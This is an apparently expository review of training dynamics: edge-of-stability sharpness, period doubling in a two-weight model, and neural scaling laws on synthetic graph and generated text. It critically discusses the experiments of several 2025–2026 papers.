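On a plot of λ against Δf, every perfect solution lies on the vertical line Δf = 0. A solution on this zero-loss line is stable if ηλ < 2 and unstable if ηλ > 2. The line does not extend down to λ = 0, because weights that produce an output of y cannot be arbitrarily small. In the example with two weights, u² + v² is at least 2uv, so any solution with uv = 2 has λ ≥ 4. In general the flattest solution has

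λ_min = 2‖x‖y/√n_eff.

If this solution is unstable, all the others are too. Setting ηλ_min = 2 gives the critical learning rate,

η_c = √n_eff/(‖x‖y),

which is 0.5 in the example. Below η_c, training can settle on a sufficiently flat solution. Above it, training can continue without diverging, but it has nowhere on the zero-loss line to settle.

The other important point is the origin, where every weight and the output are zero, so Δf = −y and λ = 0. The origin is a saddle where the gradient vanishes, so training that comes close to it slows down before moving away. Kalra and colleagues use this to explain four stages they see in real networks: an early drop in sharpness, a plateau, progressive sharpening and the edge of stability.

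In a three-layer ReLU network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the overall size of the weights fell and then rose along with the sharpness, as the saddle explanation predicts. Kalra and colleagues also started networks with the last layer set to zero, so that the output started at zero and had no wrong sign to correct, and the early drop in sharpness disappeared. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation with weight size because it removes the proposed cause.

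The early drop may also explain why sharpness only fell in some of Lee and Lee's runs. Each run had 200,000 steps, but at the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁷, the product of learning rate and steps was only 0.02. The curves for low learning rates nearly coincided when plotted against that product. A run that ends with lower sharpness than it started with may therefore have stopped before sharpness began to rise.

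### How width changes the critical learning rate

A parameterisation is a rule for scaling a network's starting weights and layer outputs as the network gets wider. In standard parameterisation, each weight starts at a random value whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit. For their theory, Kalra and colleagues used neural tangent parameterisation, which scales the layer outputs instead and trains in much the same way. In the UV model, it makes n_eff equal to the number of hidden units, n.

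Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, keeps the hidden units changing appreciably during training even in very wide networks. It sets n_eff to 1 for any n, and a wide network's output starts close to zero. The table compares the two for 512 hidden units, ‖x‖ = 1, y = 2 and unit weight variance.

| | Neural tangent | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Effective width | 512 | 1 |
| λ at the start | About 2 | About 2 |
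| λ after training with very small steps | About 2.01 | About 4.47 |
| Critical learning rate | 11.3 | 0.5 |

In the neural tangent case, λ hardly changes, and training diverges at learning rates above roughly 4/λ, or 2. A critical rate of 11.3 is far above this limit, so this network never reaches the edge of stability. In the μP network, λ more than doubles, and the network can easily train at a learning rate above 0.5.

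Networks trained on real images differ in the same way. Kalra and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks with 512 units per layer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In standard parameterisation with large starting weights, sharpness never reached 2/η, even after the loss had fallen below 10⁻⁵. With smaller starting weights, the network went through all four stages. In μP, sharpness rose from the start at small learning rates and then oscillated around 2/η.

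When comparing datasets, a failure to reach the edge of stability may be due to the size of the starting weights rather than the dataset. Kalra and colleagues also found that settings that reached the edge of stability tended to give better test accuracy. But the starting weights and learning rate varied too, so the correlation does not show that reaching the edge improved accuracy.

### Period doubling

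Just above η_c, the error stays bounded but can't settle at zero. In the example with η_c = 0.5, if η is 0.55, each step near the flattest solution multiplies the error by 1 − 0.55 × 4 = −1.2, so the error changes sign and grows by a fifth. As it grows, the curvature starts to depend on its sign, because the weights and λ are larger when the output is too large and smaller when it is too small. This difference stops the growth, and training settles into a two-step cycle.

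| | Output too large | Output too small |
|---|---|---|
| Error Δf | 0.49 | −0.67 |
| λ | 4.98 | 2.65 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 5.47 | 1.98 |
| Loss | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The threshold 2/η is about 3.64, which lies between the two values of λ and also between the two values of the true sharpness. In this cycle, sharpness jumps back and forth across 2/η instead of settling there. The cycle is stable, since two steps reduce a small deviation in the output to about 18% of its size.

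These values follow from a simpler equation. Once the two layers have equal weight, λ = 2(Δf + y) in this example, so the error alone determines the next step:

Δfₜ₊₁ + y = (Δfₜ + y)(1 − ηΔfₜ)².

Training reaches this state by itself. Each step multiplies the difference u − v by 1 + ηΔf. Over the two-step cycle the factors are 1.27 and 0.63, which multiply to 0.8, so the difference shrinks by a fifth every two steps. Infinitesimal steps would keep u² − v² fixed, so only finite steps can even out the layers in this way.

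At higher learning rates the two-step cycle also becomes unstable, and a four-step cycle replaces it. At η = 0.63, λ repeats the values 4.99, 2.37, 5.43 and 1.64. As the learning rate rises further, the cycle doubles to eight steps, then sixteen and so on, with each doubling needing a smaller increase than the last. Physicists call this the period-doubling route to chaos. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) gives the thresholds for the same equation as multiples of the critical rate. The table, which is for layers of equal weight, also converts them to learning rates for the example.

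| η/η_c | η in the example | What happens late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.828 | Below 0.414 | The error converges to zero and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | 0.414 to 0.5 | The error converges to zero, but the loss can rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | 0.5 to 0.618 | The error alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | 0.618 to 0.651 | The cycle doubles to 4, 8, 16 steps and so on |
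| 1.302 to 2 | 0.651 to 1 | Motion is chaotic, with some ranges of regular cycles |
| Above 2 | Above 1 | Almost every starting point diverges |

In a chaotic run, the error stays bounded but never repeats, and small differences between two runs grow until the runs no longer resemble each other. At exactly η = 2η_c, a small difference triples per step on average. With unequal layers, training can diverge at a lower learning rate. Kalra and colleagues found that their full UV model diverged above a learning rate of about 0.8 rather than 1.

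The first doubling also occurs in other models. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a general condition under which gradient descent has a stable two-step cycle just above the threshold. Over pairs of steps, the weights also drift towards solutions with lower sharpness. Litman shows that the two-step cycle in two-layer linear networks does not depend on their width.

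Depth changes the later thresholds only slightly. In Hofmann's limit of very many layers, the two-step cycle ends at 1.252 times the critical rate rather than 1.236, and the doublings end at 1.327 rather than 1.302. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found the same route to chaos in a three-layer linear network that learns a whole matrix.

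### From one example to thousands

Kalra and colleagues looked for this route on larger datasets by drawing bifurcation diagrams, which plot sharpness values from late in training against the learning rate. A two-step cycle gives two points at a given learning rate and a four-step cycle gives four, so period doubling appears as lines that keep forking. Values that fill a continuous range form a dense band.

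Chaos can also produce a dense band, so Kalra and colleagues calculated how much of the fluctuation in sharpness over the last 1,000 steps occurred at each frequency. A two-step cycle gives a peak at half a cycle per step, and a four-step cycle adds a peak at a quarter. If sharpness drifts slowly, most of the fluctuation is at low frequencies, and a high value now makes a high value many steps later more likely. They call this a long-range correlation in time.

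The first comparison used two-layer linear networks trained for 10,000 steps. On 5,000 random examples with one output each, the lines in the diagram forked as in the UV model, and the frequency peaks matched those of short cycles. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the diagram showed dense bands, and the fluctuations were slow at small learning rates. As the learning rate increased, the fluctuations grew and fast oscillations also appeared, which Kalra and colleagues regard as a remnant of period doubling.

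The table lists these results and the tests that followed. The fully connected students trained on 5,000 examples, and the convolutional network and ResNet-18 trained on 1,000.

| Dataset | Student | Late sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Random data, one output | Two-layer linear | Period doubling |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-layer linear | Dense bands, long-range correlations |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Four-layer ReLU | Dense bands |
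| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer convolutional network, ResNet-18 | Dense bands |
| Power-law data, B_x = 0 and B_y = 0 | Two-layer linear | Period doubling, as this is the random dataset |
| Power-law data, B_x = 1 and B_y = 0 | Two-layer linear | Dense bands |
| Power-law data, B_x = 0 and B_y = 1 | Two-layer linear | No dense bands, if the test used this setting |
| Power-law data, B_x = 1 and B_y = 1 | Two-layer linear | Dense bands |
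| Teacher-student data | Two-layer linear, μP | Period doubling |
| Teacher-student data | Four-layer ReLU, μP | Dense bands, long-range correlations |
| Noise labelled by a network trained on CIFAR-10 | Four-layer linear | Period doubling |
| Noise labelled by a network trained on CIFAR-10 | Four-layer ReLU | Dense bands, long-range correlations |

One row is uncertain because the paper describes one of its four power-law tests inconsistently. The text gives B_x = 0 and B_y = 1, but the figure's caption gives both exponents as 0. The caption is probably wrong, because it would make two of the four tests identical. The inconsistency affects the evidence that a power law in the targets alone does not produce dense bands, but not the finding that B_x = 1 produces them.

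### Why a flat spectrum gives clean forks

The result on random data is easier to understand if the input covariance is exactly flat. When XXᵀ/P is the identity and there is one output, the loss of a two-layer linear network is

½‖w − b‖² + constant,

where w is the product of its two layers and b is the input-output covariance divided by P. Along the direction of b, this is the loss of the UV model with target ‖b‖. In every other direction the target is zero. Thousands of examples then behave almost like one.

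Hofmann analysed this loss for a network with one hidden unit and proved that the two-step cycle along b is stable up to 1.236 times the critical rate. At 1.1 times the critical rate, any error in a direction other than b shrinks tenfold every two steps. Hofmann does not solve the case where the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as they do in the power-law dataset. In that case, errors in directions other than b need not disappear, and the cycle can lose its simple form.

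On a random dataset, b consists entirely of chance correlations, and its length falls from about 0.78 with 5,000 examples to about 0.25 with 50,000. If the inputs were exactly flat, the critical learning rate would be about three times as high for the larger sample. With unlimited data, b would be zero, and unless training diverges, the λ of a UV model with y = 0 can only fall. So the edge of stability on random data depends on the sample being finite.

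A similar argument helps interpret the uncertain power-law test. In a two-layer linear network with flat inputs and several outputs, each singular value of b can act as the target of its own UV model. Hofmann calls the resulting series of critical learning rates a ladder of edges. If the singular values fall as 1/k, the second critical rate is twice the first, which is also the rate at which the first direction diverges. Only one direction can therefore oscillate at any usable learning rate, so a power law in the targets alone should leave the forks clean. This agrees with Kalra and colleagues, who attribute the dense bands to the inputs.

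The ladder does not explain why Kalra and colleagues saw period doubling in their linear students with ten outputs. Hofmann found that when the ratio of the smaller to the larger of two singular values is above about 0.62, the cycle along the first direction becomes unstable before it can double. A random two-layer linear teacher with 512 hidden units and ten outputs has singular values much closer together than that.

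### What causes the dense bands

For a two-layer linear student, full-batch training depends on the data only through XXᵀ and YXᵀ, so the dense bands seen with this student on CIFAR-10 must come from those two matrices. The power-law tests narrow the cause further, because setting B_x = 1 was enough to turn forks into bands on a dataset with no edges, objects or true classes.

The inputs are also much smaller when B_x = 1, but this probably doesn't explain the bands. In the UV model, changing ‖x‖ only moves the critical learning rate η_c, and once the layers are balanced, the pattern depends only on η/η_c. The choice of exponents leaves a bigger gap in the evidence. Kalra and colleagues tried only 0 and 1, while the spectrum measured on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 0.65. Their tests show that a steep power law is enough to produce the bands, but not whether a spectrum as shallow as CIFAR-10's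 is also enough.

Dense bands do not always require a power-law input spectrum. ReLU students showed them on Gaussian inputs with labels from either a random or a trained teacher. The trained-teacher tests are more convincing because the linear and ReLU students both had four layers and learned from data made by the same recipe. In the random-teacher tests, the linear student had two layers and the ReLU student had four, and their teachers differed in the same way.

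The trained-teacher result is also evidence against the labels as the main cause of dense bands, because the linear student still showed clean forks when a network trained on real images labelled the noise. In ReLU students, the activation function alone can produce dense bands, so their presence in a ReLU network trained on photographs does not show whether the photographs' spectrum contributed.

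A useful next test would be to rescale CIFAR-10 images so that their singular values are all equal and train the linear student again. If the forks appeared, the input spectrum would be necessary as well as sufficient for dense bands in that network on that dataset. Training a ReLU student on the fully random dataset would show whether the nonlinearity produces bands even when there is no rule to learn.

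### Slow learning and other explanations

Some of the slow drift may occur because training has not finished. With B_x = 1, even a one-layer linear network has reduced its loss on random targets only a little after 10,000 steps. If the two-layer student is similarly slow, it was still learning weak directions when Kalra and colleagues measured its sharpness, and that learning could gradually change the sharpness. On flat inputs, the other directions have mostly converged by then, which leaves only the fast cycle.

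The same explanation could apply to ReLU students, which may still be learning the nonlinear part of their teacher's function. Kalra and colleagues report that longer training did not change their conclusions. But fitting all 3,072 directions of such a steep spectrum takes millions of steps, so even training several times longer would not rule out this explanation. Tracking the loss along individual directions would test it directly.

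Measuring only the largest eigenvalue can also hide simple cycles. Suppose one eigenvalue alternates between 5 and 3 while another alternates between 3 and 5. The largest is then 5 at every step, so its plot shows no cycle. With many eigenvalues near 2/η, a regular pattern in each direction could look irregular in the maximum, a possibility Kalra and colleagues raise. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the learning rate determines how many directions oscillate in deep linear networks, which suggests that researchers should track several eigenvalues as the rate increases.

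Small batches add noise that can hide any cycle. Training with batches of 512 examples gave broadly the same four stages as full-batch training. The curves began to differ noticeably at around 128 examples per batch in standard parameterisation and around 512 in μP. All these comparisons used mean squared error. Kalra and colleagues point out that cross-entropy behaves differently late in training and needs its own minimal model.

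### Why the loss can keep falling

Real networks usually keep lowering their loss at the edge of stability, but the UV model does not reproduce this. In its two-step cycle at η = 0.55, the loss alternates between 0.12 and 0.23 forever. Kalra and colleagues explain that the model has only two variables, so once sharpness is tied to 2/η, the error has to oscillate with it. Real networks have many other directions in which they can continue to learn.

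A ladder of edges removes part of this problem, since weaker directions can converge while the strongest one oscillates. The total loss then falls at first but cannot reach zero, because the oscillating direction keeps contributing to it. The loss can reach zero only if there is a solution with sharpness below 2/η, and the UV model has no such solution when η is above η_c.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, built a model that does have such solutions. Its input has two parts: x₁, which varies a lot but has no bearing on the target, and x₂, which varies little and equals the target. The student computes αβ₁x₁ + αβ₂x₂, so both parts share the weight α. With variances of 100 and 0.01, the loss is

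½·100(αβ₁)² + ½·0.01(αβ₂ − 1)².

To learn x₂, the student increases α and β₂. The sharpness is close to 100α², so it rises with α. At the learning rate of 1/20, the sharpness reaches the threshold of 40 when α is about 0.63. The weight β₁ then starts to oscillate with growing amplitude and makes the loss spike. But large swings in β₁ push α down, which lowers the sharpness until the swings die away. Then α starts to grow again. Throughout these cycles β₂ keeps increasing, so the student continues to learn.

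Liu and colleagues proved that the loss eventually approaches zero, with a final sharpness no higher than about 2/η. The proof restricts the starting weights and limits the size of β₁ during training. Some solutions have a sharpness well below 2/η. For example, one with α = 0.1 and β₂ = 10 has a sharpness of about 1.

An even smaller dataset can produce a falling loss without an input designed to be irrelevant. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, drew two inputs of two numbers each, and two targets, from a Gaussian distribution. They trained a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit. Sharpness rose to 2/η and oscillated around it, while the loss fell unevenly with occasional spikes. They note that the model of Kalra and colleagues does not reproduce this fall. An odd weakness of their result is that the sharpness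 at which each sudden drop begins depends on numerical precision, and higher precision can make the loss diverge.

A formula from Yoo and colleagues suggests why adding one more example can matter so much. Training from small weights with small steps leads to a solution in which the two layers have nearly equal weight. With one example, or with one output and inputs whose spectrum is exactly flat, this is also the least sharp solution, so if it is unstable, every other solution is too. With an uneven spectrum, less sharp solutions can exist. For example, if the input matrix has singular values 10 and 1 and the targets lie entirely along the weaker direction, the solution with equal layers is at least five times as sharp as the least sharp one. Training can then reach the edge of stability on its way to the sharper solution while there is still a stable solution it could converge to.

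*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses a two-variable loss with no data. The loss has a steep valley that becomes sharper along its length, and a weak slope pushes the weights towards the sharper end. With a learning rate of 0.3, sharpness rises to 2/0.3, or about 6.7, and stays there after some fluctuations. *Product-Stability* (2026) studies losses that depend only on the product of two weights, and gives a condition under which training converges even when it starts near a solution slightly sharper than 2/η. Neither model includes an input spectrum, so we can't use them to explain why photographs and random data give different patterns.

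Real networks seem to have flat solutions over a wide range of sharpness. The four-layer ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 stayed at the edge of stability for learning rates from about 0.18 to 3.65, so its sharpness settled at values from about 11 down to 0.55. In the UV model with balanced layers, by contrast, the learning rate can only double between the first cycle and divergence.

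## Text sampled from graphs and small language models

The datasets described so far pair each input with its own target. A language model instead trains on sequences, where the target at each position is the next token. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used synthetic sequences to investigate why a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its number of weights and of the amount of training text. Many theories trace these neural scaling laws to power laws in the text itself, such as Zipf's law. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore built text without power laws to see whether the scaling laws would disappear, then made the text more like real language in steps.

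### A random walk is a bigram model

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. A random walk starts at one node and keeps moving along an edge to a neighbouring node. If the edge from v to u has weight W(v,u), the walk moves from v to u with probability

p(u|v) = W(v,u) / Σ_w W(v,w).

When all edges have the same weight, the walk is unbiased, meaning each step is equally likely to go to any neighbour. Barkeshli and colleagues treat each node as a token, so the sequence of nodes the walk visits is a piece of text.

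A bigram model also picks each token based only on the one before it. It can be represented as a graph in which each token is a node and the edge from v to u is weighted by how often u follows v. A walk on this graph is a sample from the bigram model. Predicting the walk means learning a table of transition probabilities, as it did for the linear bigram student, but the transformers here receive up to 50 tokens and must also learn that only the last one matters.

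### Scaling exponents and the irreducible loss

Let N be the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues hold one of them fixed, vary the other, and fit

L(N) = E + A N^(−α) or L(D) = E + B D^(−β),

with separate values of all the constants for each curve. They then average the scaling exponents α and β over the curves.

E is the irreducible loss, the level the curve approaches as N or D grows. Part of it is the entropy of the next token (its average unpredictability), which no network can remove. Fits that leave out E can badly underestimate the exponent. For example, the loss 3 + x^(−1/2) falls from 4 at x = 1 to 3.1 at x = 100. On log-log axes, a straight line through those points has a slope of −0.055, about a ninth of the true exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted published losses for the Pythia language models, including E changed the exponent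 by a factor of nearly two.

Each point on a curve is the lowest test loss for one combination of N and D, taken over 14 learning rates with three random starts each. Every run made one pass through its data while the learning rate decayed to zero. Unless stated otherwise, the students were two-layer transformers in μP.

### Graphs with and without power laws

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, each pair of nodes is connected with the same small probability. The study's main graph has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, so each node has about 13 neighbours, and few have many more or fewer. All tokens are therefore about equally common, and each possible next token has a probability near 1/13. The correlation between tokens decays exponentially with the distance between them. Nothing in these data follows a power law, but the loss did, with α = 1.03 and β = 0.75.

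| Graph and walk | Nodes | Edges | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, unbiased | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Erdős–Rényi, unbiased | 8,000 | 50,000 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Erdős–Rényi, biased | 8,000 | 50,000 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Scale-free, unbiased | 8,000 | 50,000 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Erdős–Rényi, unbiased | 50,000 | 2 million | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Erdős–Rényi, biased | 50,000 | 2 million | 2.17 | 0.85 |

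In the biased walks, edge weights are drawn at random with probability inversely proportional to their value. The transition probabilities then fall exponentially with rank, so these data still have no power law. In the scale-free graph, the share of nodes with k neighbours follows a power law, falling as k^(−3), and token frequency falls roughly as rank^(−1/2).

The three graphs with 8,000 nodes give almost the same β, so adding a power law to the token frequencies made little difference. But this is a weak test of the older theories, because the frequencies fall much more slowly than under Zipf's law. Even in the linear bigram model, gradient descent converges exponentially when the frequency exponent is ½.

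The size of the graph mattered far more. From the smallest Erdős–Rényi graph to the largest, α more than tripled and β doubled, even though the rule for placing edges was the same. The values 1.03 and 0.75 are therefore specific to one graph. The average number of neighbours also rose, from about 10 to 80, so the experiments do not separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of more possible continuations.

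### Comparison with counting

The obvious way to learn a transition table is to count how often each token follows each other token. Suppose that a node has k neighbours and that the walk has visited it n times. Each estimated probability π̂ has a variance of π(1 − π)/n around the true value π, and expanding the cross-entropy to second order gives an average excess loss of

(k − 1)/(2n).

In D tokens, a node of frequency p appears about pD times, and its loss also has weight p in the average. The two factors of p cancel, so every node contributes (k − 1)/(2D), however rare it is. For an undirected graph with V nodes and M edges, the total is

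(2M − V)/(2D),

which is about 49,000/D for the main graph. With 10 million tokens, counting would come within about 0.005 of the minimum loss.

Counting therefore gives a power law in D for any finite table, whether or not the data contain a power law. This makes a data scaling law on the random graph less surprising than it first appears, but it doesn't explain why β is 0.75 rather than 1, the exponent for counting. With β at 0.75, reducing the excess loss tenfold takes about 22 times as much data, compared with ten times for counting.

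On the largest graph, β is 1.36, which is steeper than the counting baseline. This can happen because counting is not the best strategy for an unbiased walk. A learner that treats all neighbours as equally likely only has to find out which edges exist, and the share of edges it has not yet seen falls exponentially with D. A network that partly uses this strategy could improve faster than 1/D for a while. The strategy fails for biased walks, where β on the largest graph drops to 0.85. But bias hardly changed β on the 8,000-node graph, so this explanation remains a guess.

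Counting has no equivalent of the model-size exponent. On the main graph, smaller networks probably don't do worse for lack of storage. Specifying the graph's edges takes about 570,000 bits. A two-layer transformer of width 128, the narrowest in these experiments, has about 1.4 million weights, and at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about nine times that much. Larger networks more likely do better because they learn more from the same number of steps. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly say that small networks are in many cases limited by what they can learn rather than by what they can represent, and that a perfect choice of optimiser for every network size might remove the power law in N.

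### From bigrams to real text

To get closer to natural language, Barkeshli and colleagues counted token pairs in FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages, and sampled text from the resulting bigram model. They dropped pairs that occurred five times or fewer, which cut the number of distinct pairs from about 130 million to 33 million and removed much of the tail of rare pairs. They also trained transformers with one, two and four layers on the same pages and sampled text from them to make generative-teacher datasets. All runs in the table used two-layer students with a context of 50 tokens and the same batch size.

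| Source of the text | Estimated entropy | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Entropy decreases down the table because earlier tokens give more information about the next one in the lower rows. An entropy of 5.40 is equivalent to choosing among about 220 equally likely tokens, and 3.18 to choosing among about 24. These estimates are the lowest irreducible losses in the fits, so they depend on the students as well as the text. A fit to losses on real text gives an estimate of 2.80 with standard parameterisation and a context of 100 tokens.

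In these matched runs, α stops falling at the two-layer transformer, whose text gives an α of 0.497 against 0.501 for real text, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady fall as the text becomes more complex. The difference in β, 0.463 against 0.408, is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.09 among the individual curves for real text. Real text has a clearly lower α, 0.35, only in the runs with standard parameterisation, which also used a longer context and larger batches. Judged by α and β in the matched runs, a two-layer student learns from the two-layer transformer's text much as it learns from real text.

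Text from the four-layer transformer gave nearly the same results as text from the two-layer one. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that a two-layer student cannot distinguish them. If so, the exponents partly reflect the student's limits, and a deeper student might give different exponents for the two kinds of text. A four-layer student trained on real text had an α of 0.51 and a β of 0.36, but there is no matching result for generated text.

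Most of the change in α occurs between bigram text and one-layer text. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it, whereas a one-layer transformer can use all 50 tokens of context. Using any context beyond the current token may therefore matter more to α than the finer structure of language. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest experiments with text from models that use exactly two or three previous tokens, which would test this directly.

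### How well the power laws fit

The team compared each power law with one alternative, an exponential a + b e^(−cx), which has the same number of constants. The power law always had the smaller squared error. For curves in D, the paper reports that the exponential's error was 50 to 100 times larger in every case, but the errors it lists for individual datasets give ratios of about 24 for the main random graph, 6 for real text with a four-layer student and 390 for bigram text. For curves in N, the ratio ranges from 3 on the largest unbiased graph to 56 for bigram text.

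An exponential is a weak baseline because, when N or D grows by a factor of a hundred or more, any curve that slows down gradually will usually fit better than one that flattens abruptly. A stretched exponential, a sum of several exponentials, or a 1/D law with a second correction term would be a stronger baseline. The real-text runs with standard parameterisation used only six widths, so three constants are fitted to at most six points for each curve in N.

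How N grows with width also affects α. A two-layer transformer of width m has about 24m² weights in its layers and Vm in its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the V tokens. With 8,192 tokens, the two counts are equal at a width of about 340. Below that width, N grows roughly in proportion to m, and above it, roughly in proportion to m². If the loss above E fell exactly as 1/m, α would fall from near 1 for narrow networks to near ½ for wide ones, and fitting a single exponent would hide the change.

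Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted constants depend on which part of the curve they fit, and their confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. The random-graph results also depended on careful learning-rate tuning, while the results on real text seemed more robust. The evidence that loss falls gradually on data without power laws is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent.

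### Theories based on power laws in the data

The theories that derive loss exponents from power-law spectra mostly concern linear or kernel models with squared loss. The random-graph experiments show that a transformer trained with cross-entropy can have a power-law loss without a power law in the data, which does not contradict the theories for the models they cover. Barkeshli and colleagues leave open the possibility that power laws develop in the network's internal activity even when the data have none.

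Cross-entropy can itself supply a power law. On the main graph, the correct prediction gives zero probability to all but about 13 tokens, and a network can only approach zero by making its scores more and more extreme. Let ε be the total probability it still puts on impossible tokens. The excess loss is then about ε, and so is the gradient that raises the scores of the possible tokens. Raising those scores shrinks ε in proportion to its own size, so under gradient descent

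dε/dt ∝ −ε²,

and ε falls as 1/t. The same calculation explains why gradient descent learned each rare class only as 1/(πₖt). It does not explain an exponent of 0.75, and the students here used AdamW, under which the scores grow differently.

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a one-layer teacher that outputs probabilities rather than definite classes. The student's loss fell almost exponentially when those probabilities were nearly equal, but roughly as the −1/3 power of training time when they were concentrated on a few classes. Giving the data a power-law structure did not change this exponent, which also fitted saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. Both this study and the random-graph experiments show scaling without power laws in the data, but Liu and colleagues note that the random-graph experiments cannot explain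 such a small exponent in training time.

The best case for the data comes from a theory that is not limited to linear models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two properties of text. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−c), and the entropy of the next token given the previous n falls towards its limit as n^(−g). In a sample of D tokens, chance correlations are of order 1/√D, so a real correlation stands out only up to a distance of about

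n* ∝ D^(1/(2c)).

If the network quickly learns to use every token within that distance, its excess loss comes from ignoring tokens farther back and falls as D^(−g/(2c)). The measured values of g and c are 0.325 and 0.88 for TinyStories, a set of short generated stories, and 0.265 and 0.94 for Wikipedia text. These values give exponents of 0.185 and 0.141, which agreed with the learning curves of transformers trained on each collection.

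This theory does not apply to a random walk, because once the current token is known, earlier ones add no information and the entropy stops falling with n. All the remaining error comes from an imperfect transition table, the part that Cagnetta and colleagues assume is small. A power law can therefore arise without power laws in the data, even if the statistics of language set the exponent for real text.

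The exponents are harder to reconcile, since the two-layer students on FineWeb-edu had a β of 0.41. The texts differ, and Cagnetta and colleagues rescale their curves without subtracting an irreducible loss, which tends to make exponents look smaller. Liu and Gore (2026) suggest in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the two kinds of theory describe different stages of training. Early in training, predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponent depends on the data. As predictions concentrate on fewer tokens, the exponent approaches one third. This could explain why small experiments give exponents below one third, but not why the two-layer students have exponents above it.

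Power laws in the data may also have separate effects through model size and training time. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026), the student represents tokens with fixed random vectors that are too short to keep them all distinct. The derived loss depends on the length of the vectors, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and the predicted curves closely match results on Wikipedia and web text. Because the token vectors are fixed, the model isolates the effect of limited capacity from that of slow optimisation, while the transformers trained on the random graph combine the two.

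### The course of training and other graded text

Barkeshli and colleagues measured only the results at the end of tuned training runs. Neighbouring points on a curve in D come from separate runs, each with its own best learning rate, decayed to zero. A single run need not follow the same curve, and the study did not measure sharpness, so one cannot tell from the exponents whether synthetic text reproduces the training dynamics of real text.

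Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked losses within training runs and reached a different conclusion about the data. They trained a transformer on a synthetic task, arithmetic modulo 23 with expressions of length 1 to 10. When all lengths were equally common, the model learned the short expressions first, and its overall loss fell almost linearly over most of training rather than as a power law. On real text, the loss on an individual token typically stayed high, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. The times of these drops were heavy-tailed, and adding up the drops reproduced the shape of the overall loss curve.

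These results do not conflict directly with the random-graph study, because one follows a single run during training and the other compares the final results of many runs. The arithmetic task also has only ten levels of difficulty, whereas the main graph has more than 100,000 transitions of similar difficulty. If the model learned each transition suddenly, and all of them at about the same time, the overall loss would fall abruptly. Tracking the loss on individual transitions during training would show whether the model learns them at different times even though they are nearly alike.

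Synthetic text can be graded by measures other than entropy. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) prepares language models for training on real data by first training them on sequences from grids of cells that a small network updates repeatedly. It grades these sequences by how much the program gzip can compress them. The best compressibility differed between target domains, and more complex targets generally benefited from more complex synthetic data. So text that resembles real language in one respect, such as its scaling exponents, may still be a poor match for a particular use.

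## Checking a synthetic result against real data

A synthetic dataset can show that a property is enough to produce an effect, but not that the same property produces the effect in real data. In the sharpness experiments, a steep input spectrum turned clean forks into dense bands, but so did ReLU units on inputs with a flat spectrum. Kalra and colleagues describe power-law inputs as one way among many to get the bands. To find out what causes the effect in photographs, researchers can remove one property of the photographs at a time and see whether the effect goes away, although most edits change more than one property.

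| Edit to the real dataset | What the comparison tests | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Whether the effect needs a link between image and label | The lowest loss a limited student can reach, and the time it takes |
| Flatten the input spectrum | Whether the effect needs some directions to dominate | Initial sharpness, and how similar examples are to one another |
| Replace each class by Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance | Whether the effect needs anything beyond those two statistics | The range of pixel values, and any clusters within a class |
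| Train on fewer examples | Whether the effect depends on dataset size | The sample's spectrum, chance correlations, and the difficulty of the fit |

### Whitening

Whitening flattens a spectrum by multiplying the inputs by a matrix that sets every non-zero eigenvalue of the input covariance XXᵀ to 1. Engineers have long used it to speed up training, since the network then learns no direction more slowly than the others. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also ruin a network's predictions.

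Their argument applies to any network whose first layer is fully connected and starts from weights that favour no direction. That layer turns the training inputs X into Z = WX. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, the gradient for W is GXᵀ, so one step changes the layer's response to a new input x by

−ηGXᵀx.

The new input appears only through Xᵀx, its dot products with the training inputs. If researchers whiten the training and test images together, and there are no more images than input dimensions, every image is perpendicular to every other and these products are all zero. The first layer's response to a test image then stays at its random starting value, so the network does no better than chance. Wadia and colleagues found this result in experiments with linear models and three-layer networks. When they calculated the whitening matrix from the training images alone, the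 networks did better than chance but worse than on the original images.

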